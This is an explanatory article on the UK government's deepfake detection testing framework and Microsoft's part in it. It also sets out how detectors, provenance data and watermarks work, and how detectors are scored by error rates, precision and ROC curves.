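In a post quoted by Biometric Update, ACE said that sixteen teams worked through five scenarios, each with its own dataset, which the organisers released "at different moments" to see how the teams would adapt. The government listed five themes: identifying victims, election security, organised crime, impersonation and fraudulent documents. When identifying victims, police who can't tell AI-made images from photographs may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist, or stop looking for a real one.

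Separate datasets for each scenario look like a response to the main lesson of 2024. It is hard to judge how realistic the datasets were without seeing them, but a University of York team that used them called the scenarios "operationally realistic".

The government said that more than 350 people took part, while ACE put the number at over 450 across the four days, perhaps because it included organisers, observers and visitors. Even the lower figure comes to about 22 people for each of the 16 teams, so many of those present were probably not operating a detector. Attendees included members of INTERPOL and of the Five Eyes (the intelligence-sharing alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), big technology companies, and smaller firms such as Ingenium Biometric Laboratories. Phillips said in another answer that many of the international partners interested in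 the work had attended. The government would want them there because it hopes its tests will be adopted as a global standard.

No scores from the event seem to be public. The government's later case study says the event "helped assess" suppliers from the UK and abroad, so results presumably exist, but it doesn't say which tools did well or how often they were wrong.

The University of York's *York forensic speech science team commended at Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) is the most informative account by a participant. Four researchers who specialise in analysing recorded speech took part, and the organisers commended them for explainability and collaboration. Explainability matters in forensic work because an expert witness has to tell a court why a recording is fake, not just that software gave it a high score. The York researchers combined their own analysis of the recordings with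 software output, and worked closely with a Southampton team led by Williams, who had also led Southampton's 2024 entry.

Combining the software team's work with the phoneticians' is probably a sensible way to examine a suspicious recording. It is less helpful for comparing products, because it is hard to tell how much each team contributed to the result. A police force choosing a detector would learn more from the benchmark tests. Those results don't seem to be public either, nor do the test results for the four tools taken forward from 2024.

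## What is Microsoft's part in it?

Microsoft has provided a venue, a speaker and some unspecified practical help, and the Home Office calls the company a collaborator. No published document shows Microsoft building a detector for the government, running the tests or choosing the test files. It may be doing some of this, since it has done relevant research, but neither Microsoft nor the government has said so.

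### The documented role

Microsoft's first known contribution was to the 2024 Deepfake Detection Challenge. The UK government credited Microsoft and Amazon Web Services with "practical support" but didn't describe it. Both firms rent out computing power, and the teams needed a platform that could hold two million files, so it is reasonable to guess that the support was cloud computing. Trista Chen, a director of AI research at Microsoft, gave a keynote at the July showcase, according to the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE). Microsoft was not among the six teams that presented work there.

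Microsoft then hosted the live event of January 2026, most likely by supplying the rooms while ACE ran the exercise. The UK government said that it had "led and funded" the event. The University of York, whose researchers took part, named ACE as the host and Microsoft's London office as the venue. techUK's call for entries listed the Home Office, DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute and ACE as the organisers. The government said that "big tech" took part, but not whether that included anyone from Microsoft.

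In its February announcement, the government went further and said it was working with Microsoft and other companies "to create a framework". But when it listed the bodies behind the framework two weeks later, it did not name the technology companies, and it mentioned Microsoft only as the event's host. The Reuters headline about working with Microsoft "to build deepfake detection system" therefore implied a much larger role for the company than anyone has documented.

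Microsoft referred The Register back to the Home Office's statement, and no contract, memorandum of understanding or Microsoft statement about the framework appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Microsoft only provides meeting rooms or helps decide what goes into the tests. The lack of public documents doesn't prove that its role is small, because an unpaid collaboration might not need a contract.

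### A test set for detectors

If Microsoft is helping with the tests, its most relevant experience comes from its AI for Good Lab. The lab built a benchmark with Northwestern University in the United States and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 50,000 fake files from 110 systems.

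| Material | Systems used | Files from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 43 | 250 | 10,750 |
| Fully AI-generated videos | 13 | 10 | 130 |
| Videos imitating a real speaker | 14 | 10 | 140 |
| Audio clips | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

The audio total includes altered copies. The team made 250 clips with each system, then produced three more versions of every clip by adding hiss, adding background noise or changing the speed. A fraudster might make similar changes to hide signs that a voice was cloned.

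Older benchmarks tended to contain many files from a few generators (the systems that make fakes). Generators leave slightly different traces, so a detector can do very well on those it was trained on and badly on the rest. Roca and colleagues therefore took a small sample of files from each of as many generators as possible. Small samples also make it easier to add new generators. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026.

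The benchmark has only ten videos from each system, so one mistake changes a detector's score on that system by ten percentage points. The results can give a fair idea of how well a detector does on video overall, but not of which video generator is most likely to fool it.

WITNESS contributed suspicious files that journalists and human rights workers had sent to its experts for analysis. The experts labelled each file as likely manipulated, likely authentic or "inconsistent", which they used when they couldn't settle a case because, for example, the recording was too poor. These files are closer to police work than freshly generated images are, and the organisers of the 2024 Challenge had wanted more realistic data. The WITNESS files also matter as a source of likely authentic recordings, because everything the team generated itself is fake. A police force would still need to add plenty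 of genuine recordings to find out how often a detector wrongly flags them as fake.

Roca and colleagues advise organisations that want to buy a detector not to test commercial products on the benchmark. Anyone can download it for non-commercial use, and its terms forbid developers to train detectors on it, but Roca and colleagues admit that they can't enforce this. A company that had trained on the benchmark could get an excellent score with a mediocre product. A public benchmark can help researchers improve their detectors, but the Home Office wants figures to guide purchases, so it needs files that sellers haven't seen.

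### Research on proving where a file came from

Microsoft has put more public effort into provenance data (signed information about a file's origin and edits) than into detection. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026) dates the company's first provenance prototype to 2019. In 2021, Microsoft co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main technical standard for such data.

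In the month of the UK announcement, Microsoft published *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how far this approach can be trusted. The team considered a file that a generator had made and signed in a secure data centre. The file carried provenance data and an invisible watermark, and the company also kept a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content to help find similar files. The team then worked out what a checker might see after accidents or attacks. The checker might find the provenance data intact, find that it no longer matched the file, or find none. The watermark and the fingerprint could each give five results. That makes 75 combinations, 60 of which the team judged possible.

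Only 20 of the 60 allowed a checker to say with high confidence where the file came from and that nobody had changed it since. All 20 came down to one of two situations:

- The provenance data is still attached, its signature is valid and it matches the file.
- Someone has stripped the provenance data, but the watermark leads to a stored copy that matches.

A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. This was an analysis of possible cases, not an experiment, so 20 out of 60 doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass. Most files online carry no provenance data at all.

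Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real things look fake or fake things look real. For example, if a photographer took a genuine picture of a police officer hitting a protester, someone who wanted to discredit it could use an AI tool to erase a piece of litter from the pavement. The new provenance data would correctly record an AI edit, but if a social network showed only an "AI" label, the assault would look invented. The researchers propose showing viewers which part of the picture changed.

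Their chapter on detectors is the most relevant to the UK's plans. They speculate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95% of the time on images and videos from known generators, if nobody has tried to fool them. In one experiment, attackers who could query a detector but not see inside it succeeded 41% of the time. After the team trained the detector on such attacks, their success rate fell to 2%. The researchers still advise against giving the public open access to detectors or telling users how confident a detector is. An attacker who changes a few pixels and sees the score drop from 90% fake to 80% knows to continue, but he learns much less from a plain answer of "fake".

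They also see a paradox in improving detectors, because the more reliable a detector becomes, the more people will believe it when it is wrong. For this reason they treat detection mainly as a last resort, behind provenance data and watermarks. Microsoft has a stake in that ranking because it helped create the leading provenance standard, but the argument is reasonable, and the researchers openly acknowledge the standard's weaknesses, including that ordinary cameras and computers can't yet sign files securely enough.

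Young and colleagues also accept that malicious material from freely available open-source generators won't carry provenance data, so detectors are the main defence against it. A man making fake nudes of a colleague on his own computer, for example, has no reason to add it. The Home Office's focus on testing detectors therefore makes sense even if Microsoft is right about provenance, and Young and colleagues call for investment in regularly updated benchmarks that reflect real conditions.

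It is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own advice, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* (2026).

### Deepfake warnings in Teams

Microsoft's plans for Teams, its video-meeting software, suggest that it sees its place in the detection market as hosting other companies' tools. *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that Teams would support deepfake detection by outside companies from November. If a caller appeared to have a cloned voice or an AI-generated face, the other people in the meeting would see a warning. Each customer has to choose a detection company and authorise it to analyse the meetings (Loupia, 2026, *Microsoft Teams va vous avertir si un deepfake participe à votre réunion*).

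It isn't clear whether the feature arrived on time, and by early December 2026 there seemed to be no public confirmation of a launch. But some customers could already use similar products. Sensity AI's *Sensity Deepfake Detection* is an add-on for Teams in Microsoft's online marketplace, and Biometric Update's *Pindrop makes Pulse for Meetings deepfake detection tool generally available* describes a rival that works in Teams, Zoom and Webex.

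According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Microsoft Teams terá ferramenta contra deepfakes em reuniões* (2026), Microsoft Teams will get a built-in check for participants who pose as executives or colleagues. But Microsoft plans to certify other companies' detectors for judging whether a voice or face is synthetic, although its own researchers have built such detectors.

This makes it seem less likely that Microsoft is building a British detection system. In Teams, it runs the platform and decides which detectors may connect to it. Its customers also need some of the same information as a police force. A bank choosing between Sensity and Pindrop, for example, needs comparable error rates, which certification doesn't provide. Microsoft could therefore use the UK's results as well as contribute to the tests. However, none of the reports connects the Teams feature to the UK's framework, and a company can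 have commercial reasons for relying on outside suppliers in one product but not in another.

### The conflict of interest

Microsoft could gain or lose from almost any standard the framework produced. It offers tools that generate images and video, and it sells both cloud computing to government departments and Defender, security software that can warn Teams users about suspicious links. If the government told businesses to check video calls for deepfakes, demand for security products and certified Teams add-ons would probably rise. A standard that gave credit for provenance data would also benefit Microsoft.

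A conflict of interest could do the most damage in the choice of test files, even if everyone acted in good faith. If the framework had room for fakes from only twenty generators, Microsoft's staff would naturally suggest the ones they know best, which are also the ones Microsoft's detectors have probably learned to recognise. Those detectors would then score well, and a small company whose product was better on other generators would look worse than it was. Since Phillips wants the results to guide public purchases, that company could lose sales.

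The government needs people who know the subject, even though most of them work for companies with products to sell. Some generators are available only through a website, so someone has to collect their output by hand, and new generators appear all the time. Microsoft's researchers already do this work. A department that started alone would probably spend months producing a test set that was out of date by the time it was finished. Replacing Microsoft with specialist detection firms wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because those firms depend even more on how their products score.

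Microsoft's published research is also less self-serving than it could have been. The benchmark includes fakes made with VASA-1, a Microsoft research system that turns a photograph and a voice recording into a talking face, and with several generators from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has invested heavily.

It is better to keep the experts and limit what they can influence. One common safeguard is to score detectors on files that no competitor has seen. Facebook did this in its Deepfake Detection Challenge, a separate contest that Meta says it launched in 2019 with Microsoft among its partners. Entrants could check their progress on a public leaderboard, but their systems were also tested on a private set of videos. Even the best would have missed more than 40% of the fakes in that set, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake challenge results show industry leaders are ready to protect public*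 (2020). Another safeguard is to publish rules on who may take part, who chooses the files and what happens when a contributor also has a product in the test.

The UK is known to use parts of both. Biometric Update reported that the organisers of the January event released the datasets in stages, so teams presumably couldn't prepare for them. The call for entries was public but included no detailed selection rules, only a note that the Home Office would contact successful applicants.

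Much less is public about the framework itself. Phillips has refused to publish it, which keeps the tests from the public, but Microsoft and the unnamed companies helping to create them may still have seen them. The Home Office could clear this up without releasing any test files by stating which companies have seen them and whether it will score those companies' own detectors.

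## How does a deepfake detector work?

A deepfake detector splits a file into small pieces, measures each piece with a neural network and combines the results into a score for how likely the file is to be fake. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using millions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training it on examples. The score depends only on traces in the file, so a detector of this kind can't check whether someone said what a video shows them saying.

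Suppose an accounts clerk receives a 20-second video in which the company's finance director asks for an urgent payment. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, describe a detector called GenD, which would process the pictures like this:

1. It takes 32 frames spaced evenly through the video, or one about every 0.6 seconds.
2. A separate program finds the largest face in each frame, lines it up in a standard position, cuts it out with a margin around it and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels.
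3. A large neural network turns each face into a list of 1,024 numbers.
4. A small final layer multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the results and converts the totals into a probability that the frame is fake.
5. The software averages the 32 probabilities to get a score for the whole video.

The third step, which turns each face into a list of 1,024 numbers, does the most to separate real faces from fakes. None of the numbers has a simple meaning such as "blurred chin", but the network gives similar lists to faces that are similar in ways that matter for its task. If fakes differ consistently from real faces, their lists will tend to lie in a different region, and the final layer only has to draw a boundary between the two.

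The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. If the finance director's video scores 0.8, software with a threshold of 0.5 will report it as fake, but the same software with a threshold of 0.9 will not. Somebody has to choose the threshold, based on whether it would be worse to flag a real video or miss a fake one.

GenD's network processes about 120 faces a second on one data-centre chip, so a million pictures would take a little over two hours, plus the time needed to find the faces.

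GenD ignores the soundtrack, so it would not detect a cloned voice that a fraudster had put over genuine footage of the director. Detectors that use sound also cut it into pieces. The detector in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (Zong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes overlapping 25-millisecond slices and measures the energy of each in 80 frequency bands. One network processes these measurements and another processes video cropped to the mouth. The detector then compares the two moment by moment and produces a score.

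A single score also may not show whether a video's picture, voice or both are fake. Raza, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *MOZAIC*, therefore built a test set in which every clip comes in four versions: all real, fake picture only, fake voice only, and both fake. A detector has to identify the version. The clerk would have reason not to pay if any part were fake, but an investigator tracing the fraudster's tools would need to know which parts were.

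### The evidence in the file

Some of the most useful evidence that an image is fake is invisible to the eye. A camera sensor leaves fine random grain in every photograph. Many current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture and then expand it to full size. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) explain in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that the compressed version cannot hold random grain. The finished picture is therefore slightly too smooth at the finest scale. An earlier family of generators left a faint checkerboard pattern when they enlarged a small image.

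People can't see most of this. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers short silent videos of people speaking. For one generator, which animated a still from a real video, the volunteers recognised only 25% of the fakes. They also called 24% of the genuine videos fake, so they were no better than chance at telling the two apart. Yet this generator's fakes were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify.

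These traces are easily lost. The checkerboard patterns became much less useful when diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, replaced the older generators. Compression by a social media app can also remove the fine detail a detector needs.

Face swaps leave evidence where two pictures have been joined. Software that puts the finance director's face on an actor's head combines pictures that may differ in sharpness, grain, lighting and skin tone. The swapped-in face may also point in a slightly different direction from the rest of the head. *Patch-Discontinuity Mining for Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector that looks for such mismatches by comparing small patches of a face, since the patches of a real face are more consistent with one another.

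A fully generated video has no blending edges to find. Of the three video tools that Raza and colleagues used, one changes only the inner face, while the other two redraw the whole frame, including the background. Blending edges are still worth looking for because people still make face swaps, but a detector that relied on these edges would miss the newer, fully generated fakes.

A mismatch between lips and speech can show that somebody has replaced the words. People close their lips to say "b", "m" or "p", so if the soundtrack has a "b" while the speaker's mouth is wide open, the audio probably doesn't belong to the video. Developers now train lip-sync tools to redraw the mouth to fit the new words, which can remove this evidence.

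Tests by Zong and colleagues show that some evidence survives that repair, though how much depends on the lip-sync tool. Some of their fakes used other recordings of the same person, so a change of voice couldn't reveal them. A version of their detector that summarised the whole clip before comparing sound and lips caught only about 6% of the fakes with a replaced soundtrack and untouched lips, while versions that compared them frame by frame caught more than 90%. The final detector also caught about 94% of the fakes in which a tool called Wav2Lip had redrawn the mouth. But its training had included Wav2Lip, and the figure fell to 83% with another lip-sync tool that it hadn't been trained on.

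A detector can also check whether the movement of the lips fits the movement of the head, as *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) describes. The paper's detector was slightly less reliable on videos made with SadTalker, because that generator tends to keep the head almost still, leaving less movement to compare.

Other detectors look for physically implausible details. People in early deepfakes blinked too little because the makers had trained the software on photographs of people with open eyes. Ofcom also lists shadows that fall the wrong way and faces that lack the usual symmetry. These clues are easy to explain to a jury, but they are also the flaws a better generator is most likely to fix.

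The heartbeat seemed more promising. Each beat changes the amount of blood in the skin, which changes the skin's colour very slightly, and an ordinary camera can record this. Researchers assumed that making a deepfake would destroy the signal, but *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University, both in Berlin, found that it can survive. The researchers filmed twelve people, recorded the heartbeats of some of them with medical sensors, and made deepfakes from the footage. The deepfakes had a pulse that matched that of the person whose movements had driven the fake. Nobody had programmed the generator to copy a heartbeat, but the colour changes had carried over with everything else.

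The earlier detectors may never have depended on the heartbeat as much as their makers thought. The Berlin study cites work from 2020 in which a detector separated real videos from fakes better when it used much faster colour changes, equivalent to as many as 900 beats a minute. No human heart beats that fast, so the detector was probably picking up noise left by the software. The Berlin researchers think the way blood spreads across the face may still distinguish real videos, but they have only preliminary results. Peter Eisert, one of the researchers, told BBC Science Focus that a detector "that worked nicely two years ago begins to completely fail today". A forensic expert gave Ofcom a similar estimate of two to five years before a technique needs replacing.

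Synthetic speech has its own traces. Voice-cloning software commonly finishes with a vocoder, a program that builds a sound wave from a compact description of speech, and the rebuilt wave differs subtly from a recording. But a vocoder leaves the same traces when it processes a real person's voice. Raza and colleagues passed real people's voices through a vocoder without changing the speaker and labelled the results as real. A detector that treats every vocoder trace as proof of a cloned voice would wrongly label these recordings as fake.

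Some people who lose their voice to motor neurone disease speak with a synthetic copy of it. A detector that labelled a message from one of them synthetic would be correct, but the message isn't a deepfake, because it doesn't misrepresent anybody. Ofcom points out that a person often has to decide whether a file is meant to mislead.

### How developers train a detector

For GenD's main network, Yermakov and colleagues tried three networks that OpenAI and Meta had already trained on huge collections of images. Each has about 304 million adjustable numbers, and they changed only 0.03% of them, or roughly 90,000. Changing all of them made the detector worse, because it quickly became too closely fitted to the training videos and did badly on others.

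The training material was FaceForensics++, a collection from 2019. The training portion has 720 real videos and 2,880 fakes, made by four methods, which gave the researchers about 115,000 pictures of faces. For each picture the network produces a probability for "real" and one for "fake", and the training program calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

If a face is fake and the network gives "fake" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If it gives "fake" a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty. It goes through the whole collection this way up to about twenty times. GenD's full penalty has two more terms. One pulls together the 1,024-number lists of faces with the same label, and the other stops all the lists from bunching up.

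This procedure rewards a detector for using any difference between the real and fake files, even one unrelated to fakery. If all the genuine videos came from television studios and all the fakes from bedrooms, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising studios. Zong and colleagues mention earlier work showing that detectors can exploit a stretch of silence at the start of clips in some collections.

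One remedy is to train the detector on pairs, each containing a fake and the real video it was made from. Both videos then have the same background and lighting, so the most obvious difference between them is the manipulation. Yermakov and colleagues tested this by making 20 training sets with such pairs and 20 of the same size without them. The detectors trained on pairs did better on videos from other collections and overfitted later than those trained without pairs.

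### Why detectors fail on new generators

Even if the real and fake videos in a training set are perfectly matched, with no differences in studios or silences, a detector learns only how real videos differ from the output of particular generators. Similarly, a shop assistant who learns to spot forged banknotes from the work of four forgers, all of whom use the wrong paper, will become very good at feeling paper. If a fifth forger gets the paper right and the ink wrong, the assistant, who has learned only the first four forgers' habits, will accept the note.

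According to *Cross-Domain Generalization Limits of Vision Foundation Models in Facial Deepfake Detection* (2026), traditional detectors fail because they fit too closely to the "fingerprints" of the generators in their training data. Raza and colleagues demonstrated this effect. Their best detector identified the real and fake parts of 98% of clips when trained on all the generators. The figure fell to 78% when they removed the face-swapping tool from the training data and tested the detector on that tool's fakes alongside real clips.

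The effect is larger when the new generator works in a completely different way. Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on the 2019 face manipulations, on videos that seven recent generators had made from scratch. Most performed close to chance. One did worse than chance on videos from Grok Imagine, Grok's video generator, usually giving them lower fake scores than genuine videos. That detector may have learned to look for damage around the face, and a clean generated video might show less of it than an ordinary compressed recording.

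Training a detector on newer material helps only sometimes. The same researchers retrained GenD on videos from HunyuanVideo, a recent open-source generator. It became much better at recognising videos from Grok and Google's Veo, even though it had been trained on neither, but no better with Kling, another commercial generator. When they trained it on videos from a different open-source generator, its average result was worse than after training on the 2019 material. Apparently some generators leave similar traces in their videos and others don't, and it is hard to know which before trying.

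Developers also can't discard the old examples. Yermakov and colleagues found that a detector trained only on a 2025 collection did poorly on older fakes. Criminals can still use old software, so a police force needs a detector that works on both old and new fakes.

Large pretrained networks reduce the problem, though the reason is open to dispute. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) added one simple layer to each of several such networks and trained only that layer, using pictures from a single generator. The resulting detectors recognised images from many other generators and beat most of the specialised detectors the researchers tried. They attribute this to the networks' training on web pages collected after AI images had become common, often with captions that identified them. On this view, the networks had already learned to recognise the output of many generators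 before the layer was added.

The researchers have some good evidence. Without any training in detection, a network built on recent web pages matched AI pictures with the phrase "AI generated". SigLIP 2, a network released in 2025 but trained on images gathered in 2022, matched them with words such as "genuine" and "urban". The researchers then compared two versions of another network, one trained on web images and one on satellite photographs. With the simple layer added, the web version recognised 90% of the AI images in one test and the satellite version 12%. Satellite photographs lack faces, kitchens and nearly everything else in those images, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the researchers think. And a detector built on SigLIP 2 did well in most of their tests despite its older data. Exposure to AI images is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of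 it. To the extent that exposure does matter, someone will have to keep retraining the underlying networks as new generators appear.

### Detectors that give reasons

Some researchers use multimodal models, which are chatbot-like systems that accept pictures and sound as well as text and can answer in sentences, to get reasons as well as a score. *Multi-Agent Forensic Reasoning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) describes a system in which four AI agents each report observations about a video and a fifth acts as judge. The system was right about 69% of the time, on average, across 20 generators that the researchers had kept out of its training.

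The explanations need checking as much as the verdicts do. Raza and colleagues asked twelve general-purpose multimodal models to say what was fake in a clip and why, then had another AI model mark the answers out of ten against a reference. The best model scored 5.2, while a fixed answer that everything was real would have scored 4.8. The best model also spotted only 7.5% of the clips in which just the voice was fake, so it must often have accepted a cloned voice as real. A fluent paragraph about how natural that voice sounded could mislead a jury more than a bare number would. Training on examples helped a good deal, raising one open model's score from 4.2 to 7.4.

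### Finding the part that changed

A partly altered file is a separate problem, because an overall score can bury a small change. Suppose that someone has altered the director's face in only four of GenD's 32 frames. If those four score 0.95 and the other 28 score 0.05, the average is:

(4 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.05) / 32 = 0.16

A detector can recognise every altered frame correctly and still pass the video. A similar failure can happen within one picture. Zhou and colleagues' detectors performed much worse on photographs with a small edited area, and the researchers think the genuine parts outweighed the edited part when the network summarised the whole image.

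A detector can find partial edits by scoring each part of a file separately. For a picture, the output can be a map of the areas that look altered, and for a recording it can be a timeline. Training takes more work because someone has to record which pixels or which half-second changed, rather than just label the whole file "fake". Scoring each part is the only way to catch a fraudster who changes "fifteen thousand" to "fifty thousand" in a real voicemail.

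The traces also depend on the editing tool. According to *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025), a tool that fills in only a marked area tends to leave unusual noise there, while the kind now common in chatbots may redraw the whole picture and leave traces throughout.

Editing software leaves traces across the whole picture, which make detectors seem better at finding edits than they are. Nebioglu and colleagues found that most of the detectors they tested were responding to these traces, a slight smoothing of the image, rather than to the edited area. When the researchers put real photographs through only the software's compression and expansion, with nothing added or removed, one leading detector classified 91% of them as fake. In edited pictures, replacing the invented content with real content changed the share it classified as fake by only about one percentage point.

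One insurance customer might use an AI tool to remove a passer-by from a photograph of her damaged car, while another might use the same tool to add the damage. A detector that looks for the smoothing would flag both pictures but couldn't show the insurer what had changed in either. Training detectors on images with the altered areas marked improved them somewhat, but the researchers consider the problem unsolved.

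### Provenance data and watermarks

Deepfake detectors look for unintentional traces. Provenance data and watermarks are deliberate, so they can give a firmer answer, but only if someone added them and they are still there.

Under C2PA, the main standard for provenance data, a camera or an AI tool records when and how it made a file and digitally signs the record. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new entry for each change. If someone changes the file without updating the record, the record no longer matches it. A valid record therefore shows which device or company signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show whether the scene was real, because a camera would also sign a photograph of actors staging a robbery.

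A watermark is part of the content itself. The generator changes the pixels or the sound slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Google DeepMind's SynthID does this for images. AudioSeal, a tool for sound, can mark just the AI-edited part of a recording, which would solve the voicemail problem if the fraudster's software used it.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What a negative result may mean |
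|---|---|---|
| Detector | The file resembles known fakes | It is real, or the fake is of an unfamiliar kind |
| Provenance data | Who signed the file, and that it is unchanged since | Nobody signed it, or someone removed the record |
| Watermark | A particular generator made or altered the file | There never was one, editing damaged it, or the checker lacks the right software |

Both kinds of added information are easy to lose. Ofcom notes that ordinary file-editing tools can remove some provenance data, and that repeated editing, compression and sharing can unintentionally weaken a watermark. A person who wants to deceive will also try to remove this information.

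Deepfakes often have no watermark for a detector to find. Many open-source generators add one by default, but users can delete that step from the code. Meta has proposed building the watermark into the generator so that it survives when somebody modifies the model, although some developers told Ofcom that this can make the images worse.

A missing watermark doesn't show that a file is real. A program that checks only for provenance data and watermarks can't distinguish a fake made by a generator that doesn't label its output from a holiday photograph taken on an old phone, because neither file has any. Treating the missing data as a sign of fakery would also be wrong, since it would cast doubt on nearly every photograph taken before the standard existed. Ofcom warns that people filmed doing something embarrassing could dismiss a genuine video because it has no provenance data.

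If the clerk checks the finance director's video and finds neither provenance data nor a watermark, he has learned almost nothing. He might learn more from a detector if it was trained on fakes made with software like the fraudster's, but phoning the director would probably be a better check.

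## How is a detector tested and scored?

A tester runs a detector on files of known origin and counts its mistakes. In a written answer in February 2026, Phillips listed the official criteria for the UK's evaluation framework: accuracy, false positive and false negative rates, resilience to adversarial attacks, and usability in "high‑volume investigative workflows". She gave no formulas or pass marks, so outsiders can't check how the Home Office measures them. But researchers have standard ways of measuring most of them, and the Home Office has no obvious reason to invent its own.

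### Accuracy and the two error rates

Every file in a test is either real or fake, and the detector labels it as one or the other, so there are four possible results.

| | Detector answers "fake" | Detector answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| The file is fake | Fake caught | Fake missed |
| The file is real | False alarm | Real file passed |

The first two criteria on the official list are ratios of these counts:

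accuracy = (fakes caught + real files passed) / all files

false positive rate = false alarms / all real files

false negative rate = fakes missed / all fakes

Sellers tend to advertise a detector's accuracy, which is easy to misread. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, of which 79 were fake. A program that labelled every image fake would score 79% accuracy on that set. Reporting both error rates would reveal the problem, because the program's false negative rate would be 0% but its false positive rate would be 100%, with all 21 real images labelled fake.

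Some measures combine all four counts in a way that gives such a program no credit. Deshmukh and colleagues ranked detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of fakes caught, TN real files passed, FP false alarms and FN fakes missed. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The program that always answers "fake" passes no real files and misses no fakes, so the numerator is zero and the score is set to 0 by convention. A simpler alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real files passed. The same program would score 50%, as would random guessing.

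### A phone with a million images

Even the two error rates don't show how many of a detector's warnings are right. For that, an investigator needs the precision:

precision = fakes caught / (fakes caught + false alarms)

The difference is largest when fakes are rare. A seized phone might hold a million child abuse images, the upper figure in the UK government's case study. If 1% of them were synthetic, there would be 10,000 fakes and 990,000 real images. The table shows what a detector would do at two thresholds. All the rates are invented for the example.

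| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes caught | 95% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Fakes caught | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Fakes missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Real images flagged as fake | 19,800 | 990 |
| Precision | 32% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.7% |

At the looser threshold, the detector catches 95% of fakes and is right about 98% of all images, but two out of three flags are wrong because the 2% false positive rate applies to 990,000 real images. A program that called every image on the phone real would be more accurate than the detector, at 99%, but would find no fakes.

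Precision depends on the base rate (the share of fakes among all the files) as well as on the detector. If b is the base rate, r the share of fakes caught and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The same invented detector would have a very different precision in other collections:

| Base rate | Precision, looser threshold | Precision, stricter threshold |
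|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 44% |
| 1% | 32% | 89% |
| 10% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |

Many test sets are about half fake, so a buyer who looked only at precision in such a test would expect nearly every flag to be right. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calls accuracy on a balanced test "a poor deployment guide" for this reason. The share of files that are fake can also change which product is the better buy. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a detector called AIDE-ProGAN with an ensemble, which is software that combines the results of several detectors. If 1% of files were fake, 57% of AIDE-ProGAN's flags would be right but only 13% of the ensemble's, because the ensemble's false positive rate was more than nine times as high. This result reversed the practical conclusion from the study's main results.

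The Home Office can't give police a single precision figure because it doesn't know the base rate, the share of images that are fake, on the next phone they examine. It can give them the two error rates, and a force can use these to estimate precision if it has some idea of its own base rate. To get one, officers could check a random sample of 1,000 images by hand. If they found ten fakes, the true base rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%, and precision at the looser threshold between 19% and 47%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates.

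Police can also raise the base rate by removing images they already know to be real before they run the detector. PA Consulting describes software that uses fingerprints to match files against databases of known illegal images. Suppose it matched 900,000 images on the phone to photographs that police already knew to be real. The other 100,000 would contain all 10,000 fakes, so the base rate would be 10%, and the same detector's precision at the looser threshold would rise from 32% to 84%.

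### What happens when the threshold moves

The two columns for the phone describe one detector at two settings. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so comparing product A at a strict setting with product B at a loose one would be unfair. Researchers instead plot the share of fakes caught against the false positive rate at every threshold, which produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A good detector's curve rises steeply because the detector catches most fakes at thresholds that flag few real files.

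The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve as a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake will score higher than a randomly chosen real file, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a detector gives three fakes scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real files scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the fake at 0.4 and the real file at 0.7, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

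The equal error rate, which comes from the same curve, is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. A lower rate is better. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the tiny test wrongly flags one of the three real files and misses one of the three fakes, so its equal error rate is 33%.

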